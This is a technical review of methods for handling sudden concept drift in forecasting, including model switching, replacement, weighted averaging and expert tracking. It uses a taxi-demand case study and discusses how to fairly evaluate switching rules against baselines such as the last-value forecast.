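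Better inputs would fix some of the errors more directly than switching models. Twelve of the 22 days on Hofmann's list are holidays or the day after one, and their dates are known years in advance. Baier and colleagues reply that a holiday input may not be enough. On New Year's Eve, for example, demand peaked before midnight in 2012 and after midnight in 2017. Three years of training data would also include each holiday only three times. But EIA did worse than the complex model on five of six Christmas Days, so switching didn't solve the problem for that holiday either. The case for EIA is stronger for storms, although a weather forecast might help there too.

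Hofmann's thesis also contains a better simple model that he did not use as the fallback. It starts with the latest count and adds the average change at the same hour and weekday over the past four weeks. If a zone had 300 trips in the last hour and demand usually rises by 80 in the next, the forecast is 380. This model has no learned parameters. Its RMSE in 2012 was 88.19, compared with 153.89 for the last-value forecast.

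With this fallback, an unnecessary switch would reduce accuracy much less. During a blizzard, however, the model would add the normal morning increase to a count near zero, and the last-value forecast would probably be more accurate. In a milder disturbance that leaves the daily pattern intact, the weekly correction should help. Hofmann did not test which effect is larger.

### Stated limits and replication

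Baier and colleagues published the paper in the refereed proceedings of the 2020 Wirtschaftsinformatik conference and described their results as preliminary. They say the approach is probably useful only for sudden drift and requires the true outcome soon after each forecast. Its current form is basic, with only two models and no retraining after a switch. They planned to test it on another data set, possibly with a simulation study, and to work out more precisely when they could recommend it. The experiment also lacks comparisons that would separate the value of the switching rule from that of the two models.

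Later work by the same group did not fill these gaps. Baier reprinted the paper in his 2021 dissertation without testing the rule again. *Switching Scheme* mentions switching between models for normal and extreme situations as a likely remedy for sudden drift, but does not test this. No independent group seems to have published a replication, so the evidence for EIA itself still comes from one city, one pair of models and a small number of storms.

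## Other ways to combine a stable and a fast-reacting model

EIA chooses between its two models but never changes either. In some other methods, the fast-reacting model permanently replaces the stable one, sometimes after a trial period. In others, both models contribute to every forecast. The best choice depends mainly on whether the old conditions will return and how accurate the fast-reacting model is in normal times.

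### Replacing the stable model

*Paired learners for concept drift* (Bach and Maloof, 2008) trains a "stable" learner on all past data and a "reactive" one on a short window of recent data. In a steady period the stable learner is more accurate because it has seen more examples. After a change, most of its training data is out of date, so the reactive learner becomes more accurate. Once the difference in accuracy over the window is large enough, the system replaces the stable learner. Until then, the stable learner makes every prediction and the reactive one is used only to detect change.

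Bach and Maloof tested the method on two artificial problems and on meeting scheduling, electricity prediction and malware detection. It matched or outperformed three ensemble methods that needed more time and memory.

Replacement makes sense only if the fast model can become a good long-term model as it receives more data. A learner trained on a short window can do this, but the last-value forecast can't. If a taxi company permanently replaced its neural network with the last-value forecast during a blizzard, it would no longer have its better model when traffic recovered.

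*Concept Drift Learning with Alternating Learners* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) adapts paired learners to numerical prediction. At each step, the system compares a long-memory model with a short-memory one. It records a warning only if the long-memory model's error is above a fixed limit and the short-memory model is at least as accurate. The long-memory model therefore stays in place if its error is within the limit, even when the short-memory model does better, or if the short-memory model is less accurate.

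Xu and colleagues set the limit at 1%, an industrial standard for power-plant models. When more than 40% of the last 20 steps are warnings, the system replaces the long-memory model with a copy of the short-memory one and discards the older data. Once the record holds 20 steps, this takes at least nine warnings, so with hourly taxi counts, the eight-hour shift in the earlier worked example would be over before the system reacted.

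The fixed limit prevents resets when the short-memory model is more accurate only by chance in a quiet period. But someone has to know what error is acceptable, which is harder for taxi demand than for a machine covered by an industrial standard.

After a reset, the long-memory network has few training examples and could easily overfit. The method therefore falls back to linear regression until the training window contains more than twice as many examples as the network has hidden units.

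Xu and colleagues tested the method on 500 sequences from General Electric's gas-turbine simulator, each with 2,000 samples. The models had to predict power output from sensor readings without knowing the compressor's efficiency. In 265 sequences, the efficiency fell slowly but jumped up twice, as it might after maintenance. In the other 235, it declined gradually.

| Method | Mean absolute percentage error |
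|---|---|
| Network trained once | 6.799% |
| Network updated on all data | 3.189% |
| Paired learners | 0.596% |
| Alternating learners | 0.562% |

Both methods with two learners did far better than the continually updated network. But that network is a weak baseline because it gives old and new data equal weight. A single network that gradually gave old data less weight might have come much closer to their performance.

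The two paired methods differ by only 0.034 percentage points, while each method's error had a standard deviation of about 0.11 across sequences. Both ran on the same sequences, so a paired test could show whether the gap is reliable, but Xu and colleagues do not report one. They also used 20 of the 500 test sequences to choose their settings, which may have helped their method slightly.

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams*, directly compared temporary switching with replacement. They studied classifiers that receive the true outcome for only some examples. A standard learner trains on each example once, while a "risky" learner trains on the same recent examples many times, so it adapts quickly but may overfit.

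In their switching mode, the system uses whichever learner has the lower recent error, much as EIA does, and both learners keep training. "Elevating" adds a replacement step, in which a copy of the better learner overwrites the worse one if their errors differ significantly. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\epsilon_r-\epsilon_s}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2/N_r+\sigma_s^2/N_s}},$$

where $\epsilon_r$ and $\epsilon_s$ are the mean errors of the risky and standard learners, $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of those errors, and $N_r$ and $N_s$ are the numbers of errors in each average. ADWIN, the drift detector described earlier, sets the length of the averaging window.

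On 14 real data streams, Korycki and Krawczyk found no significant difference between switching and elevating. On artificial streams, changing the significance level from 1% to 20% hardly affected accuracy. Copying may do little harm here because both learners keep learning afterwards. This would not apply to a pair that includes a fixed last-value forecast, which does not learn.

The following results are for their most extreme risky learner, which repeats only the newest example, when 1% of outcomes are available. The measure is kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect predictions.

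| Method | Decision tree | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner alone | 0.303 | 0.123 |
| Risky learner alone | 0.254 | 0.289 |
| Switching | 0.350 | 0.266 |
| Elevating | 0.347 | 0.268 |

With decision trees, switching between the two learners worked better than using either alone, so each must have been useful at different times. With linear classifiers, the risky learner was much better than the standard one, and pairing them reduced accuracy because any switch to the weaker learner could be a mistake. There is a similar risk with EIA in ordinary hours.

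### A trial before replacement

A false alarm does a lot of damage if the system responds by discarding a model with years of training. *DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Jothimurugesan and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by having a sensitive alarm start a trial instead of discarding the model immediately. The method has two states, stable and reactive.

In the stable state, the system trains and uses one model. It also keeps snapshots of that model from the points in the two latest time windows at which it performed best. When a new batch of examples arrives, the system tests the better snapshot on it. The alarm condition is

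$$R_t(w_b) > R_b+\delta,$$

where $R_t(w_b)$ is the snapshot's average loss on the new batch, $R_b$ is its best earlier loss and $\delta$ is the tolerated increase. The snapshot stays fixed, which makes slow drift easier to detect. A model that kept learning could partly adapt and hide the change.

The alarm moves the system into the reactive state, where it starts a new model from scratch and continues to train the old one. For each batch, it uses whichever model did better on the previous batch. Halfway through the reactive state, it saves a snapshot of the new model. It then compares this snapshot with one of the old model on all data from the second half, which is a fair test because neither snapshot has trained on that data. The new model takes over only if its snapshot's loss is lower by a smaller margin $\delta'$, which Tahmasbi and colleagues set to half of $\delta$.

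The system ends the trial early if the alarm condition stops holding. This also helps if a real drift follows a false alarm, because a new trial then starts with a model trained only on the new conditions.

Tahmasbi and colleagues prove a guarantee by comparing DriftSurf with Aware, an imaginary algorithm that knows exactly when each drift occurs and restarts its model at that moment. Suppose that the statistical error of a model trained on $n$ examples is at most

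$$H(n)=hn^{-\alpha}, \qquad \tfrac12\leq\alpha\leq1.$$

Some time after a drift, the expected gap between DriftSurf's loss and the lowest possible loss on the data since that drift is, with high probability, at most

$$\frac{7}{4^{1-\alpha}}H(n).$$

The factor is 3.5 for $\alpha=1/2$ and 7 for $\alpha=1$, so DriftSurf's bound shrinks at the same rate as Aware's as data accumulate but can be up to seven times as large.

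This guarantee would not help during a storm in the taxi test. It applies only after at least three full windows have passed since the drift, and it assumes that the change is abrupt and harms the old model for a sustained period. The proof also requires batches of more than $16/\delta'$ examples. With losses scaled from 0 to 1 and $\delta'=0.05$, each batch needs more than 320 examples, but an hour of the taxi test has 20.

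Tahmasbi and colleagues ran the experiments on 13 streams of classification data, once with full training for every model and once with a fixed amount of training time that each algorithm had to divide among its models. The error rates below are averages over the 13 streams.

| Method | Full training for every model | Fixed total training time |
|---|---|---|
| DriftSurf | 21.9% | 22.9% |
| Same alarm, immediate reset | 22.4% | 22.5% |
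| MDDM, another drift detector | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| AUE, an ensemble of ten models | 22.8% | 30.3% |
| Aware | 22.8% | 22.7% |

With full training, the trial period reduced the average error rate by about half a percentage point compared with an immediate reset. The largest gain was on electricity data, where the error rate fell from 32.0% to 29.0%. With a fixed training budget the advantage disappeared, because training two models during a trial left less time for each. A last-value forecast needs no training, so it would avoid this problem.

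Aware did slightly worse than DriftSurf when every model had full training, even though it was given the time of each drift. Restarting is sometimes the wrong response to a real drift because the old model can still be useful. In a separate comparison, making DriftSurf wait until the end of the trial to switch to the better model raised its average error rate from 22.1% to 22.9%.

Tahmasbi and colleagues criticise paired learners for being, in effect, always in the reactive state, so nothing limits false switches during stable periods. The same criticism applies to EIA, although its false switches do less damage because EIA keeps both models.

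Recent work still uses trial models. *Online hierarchical partitioning of the output space in extreme multi-label data stream* (2025) applies them to classifiers that assign several labels to each item. The system starts an alternative learner after several drift signals in a row, and this learner may replace the current one if a statistical test finds a significant difference.

### Averaging the two forecasts

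A system can average the two models' forecasts instead of choosing between them, giving more weight to the model with the smaller recent error. Liu and colleagues developed two such methods, inspired by EIA. Both combine a model trained on the full history with one trained on the latest 200 values.

Error Contribution Weighting (ECW) uses only the latest squared errors. If these are $\epsilon_a$ for the full-history model and $\epsilon_p$ for the recent-history model, the weights for the next forecast are

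$$w_p=\frac{\epsilon_a}{\epsilon_a+\epsilon_p}, \qquad w_a=\frac{\epsilon_p}{\epsilon_a+\epsilon_p}.$$

In the worked example, with the last-value forecast as the fast model, ECW reacts quickly both when the shift starts and when it ends. The last-value forecast has a weight of 17% in hour 1, 44% in hour 2 and 93% from hour 3 to hour 9. The weight drops to 1% in hour 10, the first hour after the system has observed the end of the shift.

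This speed makes ECW very sensitive to chance errors. In a normal hour, the complex model might miss by 50 trips while the last-value forecast happens to miss by 10. ECW would then give the last-value forecast 96% of the weight in the next hour.

We can estimate the cost of this noise. Suppose the two models' errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations $a$ and $b$, and are independent of each other and over time. The mean squared error of ECW is then

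$$\frac{ab}{2}+\frac{a^2b^2}{(a+b)^2}.$$

With the long-run errors from the taxi test, $a=50.478$ and $b=115.871$, the RMSE is 64.5 trips, 28% higher than the complex model's. If the same formula used long-run mean squared errors instead of the latest ones, the RMSE would be 46.3, lower than either model's. The weights are therefore sensible in principle, but one error is too little data to set them. The weighted average was also less accurate than the complex model in the actual taxi test.

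Averaging is much safer when the models are equally accurate. With $a=b$, the formula gives an RMSE 13% lower than either model's, even with noisy weights. This may be one reason Liu and colleagues had better results with two similar machine-learning models.

Their other method, Gradient Descent Weighting (GDW), starts with weights of 0.5 and adjusts them after each forecast. The forecast is $w_p\hat y_p+w_a\hat y_a$, and its residual is

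$$r=y-w_p\hat y_p-w_a\hat y_a.$$

To reduce the squared error $r^2$, the method should move each weight against its gradient. For the recent-history model, the gradient and the update are

$$\frac{\partial r^2}{\partial w_p}=-2\hat y_p r, \qquad w_p\leftarrow w_p+2\eta\hat y_p r,$$

with a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.01. The weights do not have to add up to one, so GDW can also correct a forecast when both models are too high or too low.

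However, Liu and colleagues print the gradient as $-2\hat y_p r^2$, with the squared error in place of the residual, which loses the sign of the error. If both models predict 0.8 and the outcome is 0.5, the weights should fall from 0.5 to 0.4952, but the printed formula raises them to 0.5014. For a series that is always positive, such as taxi demand, the weights could never fall. The mistake appears in both the equations and the pseudocode. The results may still come from a correct program, but anyone using the method should check the public code first.

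The test used three artificial data sets, one each for sudden, incremental and gradual drift. Each contained 2,000 series of 2,000 values, with the last 350 reserved for testing. To simulate sudden drift, Liu and colleagues generated two series and joined them at a random point. The models were versions of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. These are the results for sudden drift.

| Method | Mean RMSE | Median RMSE |
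|---|---|---|
| GDW | 0.4056 | 0.2899 |
| Autoregression on the last five values | 0.5516 | 0.5110 |
| Exponential smoothing, fitted to 200 values | 0.5525 | 0.5286 |
| ECW | 0.5812 | 0.4162 |
| Best single LightGBM model | 0.7379 | 0.5490 |

GDW's mean RMSE was 26% lower than the best baseline's. ECW did well on a typical series but so badly on some others that its mean RMSE was higher than those of two of the statistical baselines.

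These results are weaker evidence about sudden drift than they seem. Both halves of each series come from the same process, in which every value depends on the previous three. Once three values after the join are available, the correct forecasting rule is the same as before. The data therefore contain an abrupt jump but no lasting change in how the series behaves.

One baseline, a fitted autoregression on the last three values, has exactly the right form for this process, so it should come close to the lowest possible error if it received each new value. Yet its mean RMSE was 0.5973, almost 50% higher than GDW's. Perhaps the statistical baselines did not receive new values as promptly as GDW did.

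GDW and ECW had another advantage because their final forecasts averaged four combinations of models, while each baseline was a single model. Liu and colleagues did not include a plain average of the same LightGBM models, which would have shown how much the changing weights contributed. They also left EIA out of their 12 baselines. They describe it as a classification method, although Baier and colleagues designed it for numerical prediction, and this misunderstanding may be why they omitted it. Without EIA, their results don't show whether averaging is better than switching.

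Averaging can also account for uncertainty about when the last change occurred. In *A Bayesian Approach to Concept Drift*, Bach and Maloof assign a probability to each possible date of the most recent drift. They train models on different blocks of data, update the probabilities based on how well those models predict, and drop unlikely dates. This approach was generally more accurate or faster than the methods they compared it with. It needs more than two models, but it can keep several possible drift dates after an alarm instead of choosing one immediately.

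### Guarantees for any sequence of outcomes

DriftSurf's guarantee depends on assumptions about the data. Guarantees from work on "prediction with expert advice" need no such assumptions, because they hold for every possible sequence of outcomes. An "expert" here is any source of forecasts, such as a neural network or the last-value rule. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (György, Linder and Lugosi, 2012) measures a method by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best switching strategy chosen in hindsight.

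Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the fixed-share algorithm for this problem. It forecasts with a weighted average and updates the weights in two steps. With two experts whose latest losses are $L_1$ and $L_2$, it first reduces each weight according to the loss,

$$v_i=w_i e^{-\eta L_i},$$

and then moves a fixed share $\alpha$ of each weight to the other expert:

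$$w_1\leftarrow(1-\alpha)v_1+\alpha v_2, \qquad w_2\leftarrow(1-\alpha)v_2+\alpha v_1.$$

Without the second step, the weight of the last-value forecast would shrink towards zero over months of normal demand and could take a very long time to recover in a storm. The sharing step stops any expert's weight from getting that small, and it takes only constant computing time per weight in each round.

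For squared errors of forecasts and outcomes between 0 and 1, a plain weighted average with $\eta=1/2$ has a regret of at most

$$2\left[\ln n+k\ln(n-1)+(T-1)H\!\left(\frac{k}{T-1}\right)\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of experts, $T$ is the number of rounds, $k$ is the number of switches in the best strategy, and $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This version of the bound assumes that the user knew $k$ in advance and set $\alpha=k/(T-1)$.

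For the taxi test, $n=2$, $T=56{,}951$ and $k=365$, so $\alpha$ is about 0.0064. The entropy term $H$ is 0.03875, and the bound is

$$2\,(0.69+0+2{,}207)\approx4{,}416.$$

To interpret this number, suppose each zone runs the algorithm separately and its hourly counts lie between 0 and 1,000 trips, so a loss of 1 means missing by 1,000 trips in one hour. On this scale, EIA's total loss over the whole test averaged only about 144 per zone. Under the bound, each switch can add an extra loss of about 12, equal to 12 hours of the worst possible error, whereas EIA's periods on the simple model lasted about four hours on average.

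A more elaborate way of combining the forecasts reduces the bound to a quarter of its size, or 1,104, which is still more than seven times EIA's total loss. Even if the best switching strategy made no errors, this bound would allow an RMSE of 139 trips, higher than that of the last-value forecast on its own. The guarantee is valid but has no practical value for so many short switches.

With no switches and $\alpha=0$, by contrast, the first bound is only 1.4, so the algorithm's RMSE would be at most 50.7 trips, compared with 50.5 for the complex model. Nearly all of the bound for 365 changes therefore comes from having to follow those changes, rather than from competing with the better of two fixed models.

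A worst-case bound can be much higher than the actual loss, so the behavior of the weights is also worth checking. In the worked example, with the same scale and settings, the last-value forecast's weight settles at 41% in normal times and rises to only 54% after eight hours of the shift. The theory requires a learning rate that is safe even for errors of 1,000 trips, and at this rate an error of 400 trips has little effect on the weights.

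If the two models' errors are uncorrelated in normal times, the 41% weight raises the RMSE from 50 to about 54 trips. A larger $\eta$ would make the algorithm react faster and give the last-value forecast less weight in normal hours, but this bound would no longer apply.

Herbster and Warmuth also developed a version for losses of at most one. Its regret bound depends on the number of switches and the loss of the best switching strategy, but not on the length of the sequence, so long stretches of accurate forecasts add little to the allowed regret. This bound suits a system with years of normal operation and a few storms better than the fixed-share bound does.

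### Choosing by predicted loss

EIA assumes that the model with the smaller recent error will also do better in the next hour. Economists have a way to estimate this instead. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006), Giacomini and White test whether two forecasts are equally accurate given what the forecaster currently knows. If they are not, a regression can predict the difference in their losses, and the forecaster uses the forecast with the lower predicted loss.

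For the taxi system, let $d_t$ be the complex model's latest error minus the simple model's. In the worked example, this difference is −60 in normal times. A basic regression would predict

$$\hat d_{t+1}=-60+\phi(d_t+60),$$

where $\phi$ measures how much of an unusual difference lasts into the next hour. The system uses the simple model if the prediction is positive, or

$$d_t>60\,\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}.$$

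The simple model needs a lead of more than 60 trips in the latest hour with $\phi=0.5$, and more than 240 with $\phi=0.2$. The switching margin therefore comes from a regression on past data, whereas the designer of an EIA system would have to pick one by hand.

In the eight-hour shift, the simple model leads by 290 trips after hour 2, so the system switches to it with either value of $\phi$. After hour 9 the complex model leads by 400, and the system switches back at once. The total saving is 1,340 trips, compared with 1,160 for EIA.

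The regression can also include the hour, the date or a storm warning. It could then learn to avoid the last-value forecast just before the morning rush and at Christmas.

Holidays and storms are rare, and the errors during storms are so large that they could dominate the estimate of $\phi$ and produce a rule that works badly in ordinary hours. Adding more variables would make this worse.

Zhu and Timmermann's *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models* (2022) studies when this kind of choice improves on using one model throughout. Choosing helps only if the information used to choose predicts the models' relative accuracy well enough to outweigh the errors in estimating the rule. The paper applies this idea to forecasts of inflation and stock returns. A taxi company could check the same condition by fitting the rule on early years and testing it on later ones.

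### Needs, speed and cost

All these methods need prompt true outcomes, but they differ in what else they need and in what they cost when nothing has changed.

| Method | Needs | Reaction to a sudden change | Cost in normal times |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Two finished models and an averaging window | Switches in hour 3 of the worked example | Occasional false switches |
| Alternating learners | Two trainable models and an acceptable error level | Replaces the old model after at least nine warnings | Training both models, and lost data after a false reset |
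| Elevating | Two trainable models and a significance test | Switches as soon as the estimated errors cross | Training both models, and some wrong switches |
| DriftSurf | One trainable model, an alarm threshold and large batches | Uses the new model one batch after it becomes better | A second model during false trials |
| ECW | Two models and their latest errors | Changes the weights after one error | A large loss of accuracy if one model is much worse |
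| GDW | Two models and a learning rate | Depends on the learning rate and the scale of the data | Small, continual changes in the weights |
| Fixed share | Limits on the errors and an estimate of the number of switches | Slow at the learning rate used in the proof | Permanent weight on the worse model |
| Predicted loss | A history with enough disturbances | Can switch after one informative error | Errors in the estimated rule |

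For short disturbances such as storms, it makes sense to keep both models and switch between them, because the old conditions will return and averaging the two models' forecasts can reduce accuracy in normal hours. Choosing the model with the lower predicted loss is the most natural extension of EIA here, if there is enough history to estimate the rule.

Replacing the old model is more suitable for lasting changes, such as a recalibrated sensor or a new competitor. A trial period is worthwhile if the old model was expensive to train and false alarms are common. A company that expects both temporary and lasting changes could use the last-value forecast immediately and train a replacement in the background. The replacement would take over only if it did better than both existing models for long enough to rule out a temporary change, such as a storm.

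## What a fair test of a switching rule requires

The taxi test does not show how much of EIA's result came from the switching rule. Baier and colleagues also did not count late or mistaken switches. A better test would score forecasts in time order, include stronger competitors, and report results for shifts and normal periods separately.

### Predict, score, then learn

Prequential ("predictive sequential") evaluation follows the order in which a system would have worked. At each step the system makes a forecast from past data, and the researcher scores it against the outcome. Only then may the system use that outcome to update a model or an average of recent errors. In *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012) recommend this procedure for data streams. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data at random into training and test sets, assumes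 independent examples from an unchanging distribution.

A random split of the taxi data would be misleading. A training set with 80% of all hours would contain about 19 of the 24 hours of 27 January 2015, so the complex model would have learned from the blizzard before forecasting the other five. It would also have learned from later years, which no real forecaster could do.

When both models are fixed, a prequential test needs only one run of each. Switching doesn't affect their forecasts, so a researcher can store every forecast and outcome and replay any number of switching rules on the same log. This doesn't work for models that retrain after an alarm, because the alarms a rule raises change the models' later forecasts.

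The average error over the whole test is a good final result but shows changes poorly. Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues therefore also calculate an average that gradually forgets old losses, giving each loss $\alpha$ times the weight of the next one. With $\alpha=1$, this is the ordinary average. They ran the Page-Hinkley test on both averages for four simulated streams and two learning algorithms, with an abrupt change at a known point. On the ordinary average, the test missed the change in seven of the eight combinations. With forgetting, it found the change in almost every run, though more slowly as $\alpha$ approached 1. On one stream, the delay rose from 486 examples with $\alpha=0.997$ to 1,076 with $\alpha=0.9993$.

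They also compare two models over time using the logarithm of the ratio of their accumulated losses. With forgetting, this log ratio has the same sign as EIA's own comparison if both use the same weights. It is useful for plotting which model is ahead, but it is not independent evidence that EIA chose well.

### The competitors

A fair test compares the switching system with at least each of its two models used alone. If either model does better alone, the switching system has no use, and if the simple model does, the complex model is also a waste of effort.

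A fair test also compares the switching rule with an average of the two models' forecasts that uses fixed weights chosen on earlier data. Baier and colleagues tested only an average whose weights followed recent errors. If the two models' errors in the taxi test were independent, fixed weights based on their long-run errors would give an RMSE of about 46 trips, compared with 50.4 for EIA. The errors are probably correlated, and if the correlation is above 0.44, including the last-value forecast would not reduce the error, so the fixed-weight average would have to be tested to find out whether it helps.

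A drift detector used as a baseline needs a sensible rule for returning to the complex model, such as switching back after a fixed period or comparing the two models' errors after each alarm. It also needs as much tuning as the switching rule being tested. Another control should switch at random times but use the simple model for as many hours as the tested rule does. If the tested rule does no better than this control, its timing has no value.

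Finally, a hindsight selector picks the model with the smaller error in each hour, after the outcomes are known. No real rule can do this, but the selector's gain is the largest that switching between the two models could bring. If that gain is small, there is no point in searching for a better rule.

This limit is very generous because the selector also benefits from chance. Suppose the two models' errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with their long-run RMSEs from the taxi test. Even if demand never shifted, the last-value forecast would be more accurate in 26% of hours, and the hindsight selector's RMSE would be 40.9 trips, 19% below the complex model's. A stricter version lets the selector change models only a fixed number of times, such as twice per storm.

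### Measuring delays and false switches

Brzezinski and Stefanowski, in *Classifiers for Concept-drifting Data Streams*, name two crucial factors in judging a classifier for changing data: its accuracy and its ability to adapt. For a switching rule, the second factor consists of several quantities:

- **Reaction delay:** the number of hours from the start of a shift until the system uses the simple model.
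- **Return delay:** the number of hours after the shift in which it still uses the simple model.
- **False switch:** a change to the simple model when no shift is in progress.
- **Missed shift:** a shift that ends before the system reacts. Leaving these out of the average delay would make a sluggish rule look fast.

The invented log below shows how to calculate them. An error is the forecast minus the true count, in trips. The shift lasts from hour 5 to hour 10, and the rule uses the model with the smaller mean absolute error over the previous three hours.

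| Hour | Complex error | Simple error | Model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 110 | complex |
| 2 | −40 | −120 | complex |
| 3 | 60 | −100 | complex |
| 4 | −50 | −110 | complex |
| 5 | 400 | 450 | complex |
| 6 | 380 | −100 | complex |
| 7 | 420 | 120 | simple |
| 8 | 400 | −110 | simple |
| 9 | 390 | 100 | simple |
| 10 | 410 | −120 | simple |
| 11 | −50 | −450 | simple |
| 12 | 40 | 110 | simple |
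| 13 | −60 | −100 | complex |
| 14 | 50 | −120 | complex |
| 15 | −190 | −20 | complex |
| 16 | 50 | 110 | simple |
| 17 | −40 | −120 | simple |
| 18 | 60 | −100 | simple |
| 19 | −50 | −110 | complex |
| 20 | 50 | 110 | complex |

The rule switches four times. Its reaction delay (hours 5 and 6) and return delay (hours 11 and 12) are two hours each. It makes one false switch, which follows a single unlucky forecast in hour 15 and lasts three hours.

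| Method | Shift | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex model alone | 2,400 | 840 | 3,240 |
| Simple model alone | 1,000 | 1,790 | 2,790 |
| Equal average of the forecasts | 1,370 | 1,145 | 2,515 |
| Random switching, expected total | 1,770 | 1,268 | 3,038 |
| Switching rule | 1,230 | 1,490 | 2,720 |
| Hindsight selector, two switches | 950 | 840 | 1,790 |
| Hindsight selector, no limit | 950 | 670 | 1,620 |

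The rule saves 520 trips compared with the complex model, or 36% of what the two-switch selector saves. It falls 930 trips short of the selector, losing 280 to the late reaction, 470 to the late return and 180 to the false switch. No rule based on past errors could have avoided the 280 trips lost in hour 6 or the 400 lost in hour 11, so better use of the same errors could have saved at most 250 more trips.

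The equal average has a lower total than the switching rule, partly because shift hours make up 30% of the log. With about 14 more hours like the first four, the rule would have the lower total. The total applies only to this log's mix of storms and quiet days, but separate columns for the two periods let readers work out the result for their own mix.

Switching itself can also do harm. If each switch is as harmful as $c$ trips of error, the test should add $c$ times the number of switches to the total error. The rule in the log then beats the complex model only if $c$ is below 130. Without the false switch, it would save 700 trips of error with two switches, and the limit would rise to 350. The averaged forecast has no switching penalty.

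### When repeating the last label wins

Research on classifiers shows the risk of testing without the right baseline. A popular data set for testing methods that adapt to drift contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is up or down compared with its average over the last 24 hours. The correct answer is "down" 58% of the time.

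Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a rule that repeats the last label, which is the last-value forecast applied to categories. The rule was right 85.3% of the time because the labels come in long runs of "up" or "down". If successive labels were independent, it would have been right 51% of the time.

Few of the methods built for drift beat the last-label rule. Žliobaitė ran 11 learning algorithms from MOA, a software package for data streams, and only two beat it, with accuracies of 88.6% and 86.7%. Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013), in *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them*, collected results from published papers and found that 6 of 16 methods beat it. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, found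 that 6 of 18 did. The highest of these accuracies, 89.6%, came from a test on only part of the data.

The last-label rule does not win everywhere. Let $P_2$ be the share of the rarer label and $q$ the probability that this label follows itself. Always predicting the commoner label has an accuracy of $1-P_2$. The last-label rule is wrong only when the label changes, and changes in the two directions are about equally frequent, so its accuracy is

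$$1-2P_2(1-q).$$

The last-label rule, which predicts that the previous label will repeat, is more accurate than always predicting the more common label if $q>0.5$, where $q$ is the probability that the rarer label is followed by itself. In the electricity data, $q$ is 0.83. In a data set on ozone levels, only 3% of days have high ozone and $q$ is 0.11. Always predicting an ordinary day is right 97% of the time there, and the last-label rule is right 94% of the time.

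A drift detector can improve accuracy even if its restarts have nothing to do with drift. Žliobaitė considered a system that ignores all inputs, predicts the most common label since its last restart, and restarts at random. Its accuracy is 58% without restarts and 85% with a restart at every step. Between these extremes, accuracy rises as restarts become more frequent.

Žliobaitė and colleagues confirmed this by replacing a classifier's drift detector with random alarms. On the electricity and forest-type data, accuracy rose with the number of alarms, and frequent random alarms beat the real detector. The same happened after they shuffled the inputs within each class, which was meant to remove the drift but kept the runs of identical labels. When they shuffled the whole data set, which also broke up the runs, false alarms reduced accuracy. High accuracy on data with long runs therefore does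 not show that a detector works.

For taxi demand, by contrast, the last-value forecast is much worse than the complex model on average, so switching to it at random would increase the error. But on any series where the last value is usually the better forecast, even a useless rule would look good if it switched to it often enough.

As a remedy, Bifet and colleagues proposed a measure that compares a classifier's accuracy $p$ with the accuracy $p_{\text{per}}$ of the last-label rule:

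$$\kappa_{\text{per}}=\frac{p-p_{\text{per}}}{1-p_{\text{per}}}.$$

The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a classifier that only matches the last-label rule, and negative for one that does worse. The best algorithm in Žliobaitė's test scores 0.22, and the Drift Detection Method, with 82.7% accuracy, scores −0.18.

When one label is very common, a classifier can beat the last-label rule by always predicting that label. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore combine the new measure with the ordinary kappa $\kappa$, which compares a classifier with chance:

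$$\kappa^{+}=\sqrt{\max(0,\kappa)\,\max(0,\kappa_{\text{per}})}.$$

A classifier gets a positive score only if it beats both baselines. Bifet and colleagues used $\kappa^{+}$ for the first measure alone, so readers have to be careful with the notation. MOA's *temporal dependency in classification* documents both the last-label rule and the first measure, so both are easy to report.

Another remedy is to give the classifier the previous label as an input. This greatly improved accuracy on the electricity and forest data, but only to about the level of the last-label rule or slightly above it.

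For numerical forecasts, the equivalent of the first measure is one minus the ratio of the system's mean squared error to that of the last-value forecast. In the taxi test, EIA and the complex model alone both easily pass with a score of 0.81, but this overall score doesn't show how they differ in the 706 hours when EIA used the simple model. In those hours, EIA scores exactly 0, because the simple model is the last-value forecast, and the complex model scores −0.19.

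The electricity data are still in use. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports that a model's error rate on them settles at about 0.146, and suggests this may show that the model can adapt. The last-label rule does almost as well, with an error rate of 0.147.

### Simulated drift and real data

Researchers can measure delays and false switches only if they know when each shift began and ended. Most comparisons of drift detectors therefore use artificial data, as *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (2022) explains. In *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018), for example, a sudden drift starts at step 5,000 and is complete one step later. Researchers can repeat such a simulation hundreds of times and vary the size and length of the shift to find out where a rule starts to help. But the answer depends on how realistic the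 simulated shifts are. The artificial series of Liu and colleagues, for instance, contained a jump but no lasting change in behaviour.

Real data contain realistic shifts, but the dates of those shifts are usually unknown. Baier and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a true record of the drifts in taxi demand. The electricity data contain one change with a known date, 2 May 1997, when the market opened to trade between neighbouring regions and three inputs that had been constant began to vary. That change in the inputs does not establish that prices began to depend on them differently.

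A gain in accuracy is hard to interpret when the dates of the shifts are unknown. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift* (2012), adding a drift detector made two classifiers more accurate on the electricity data. The paper leaves open whether the detector had found abrupt changes or an accumulation of gradual ones. Žliobaitė's result suggests a third explanation, that frequent restarts alone improved accuracy.

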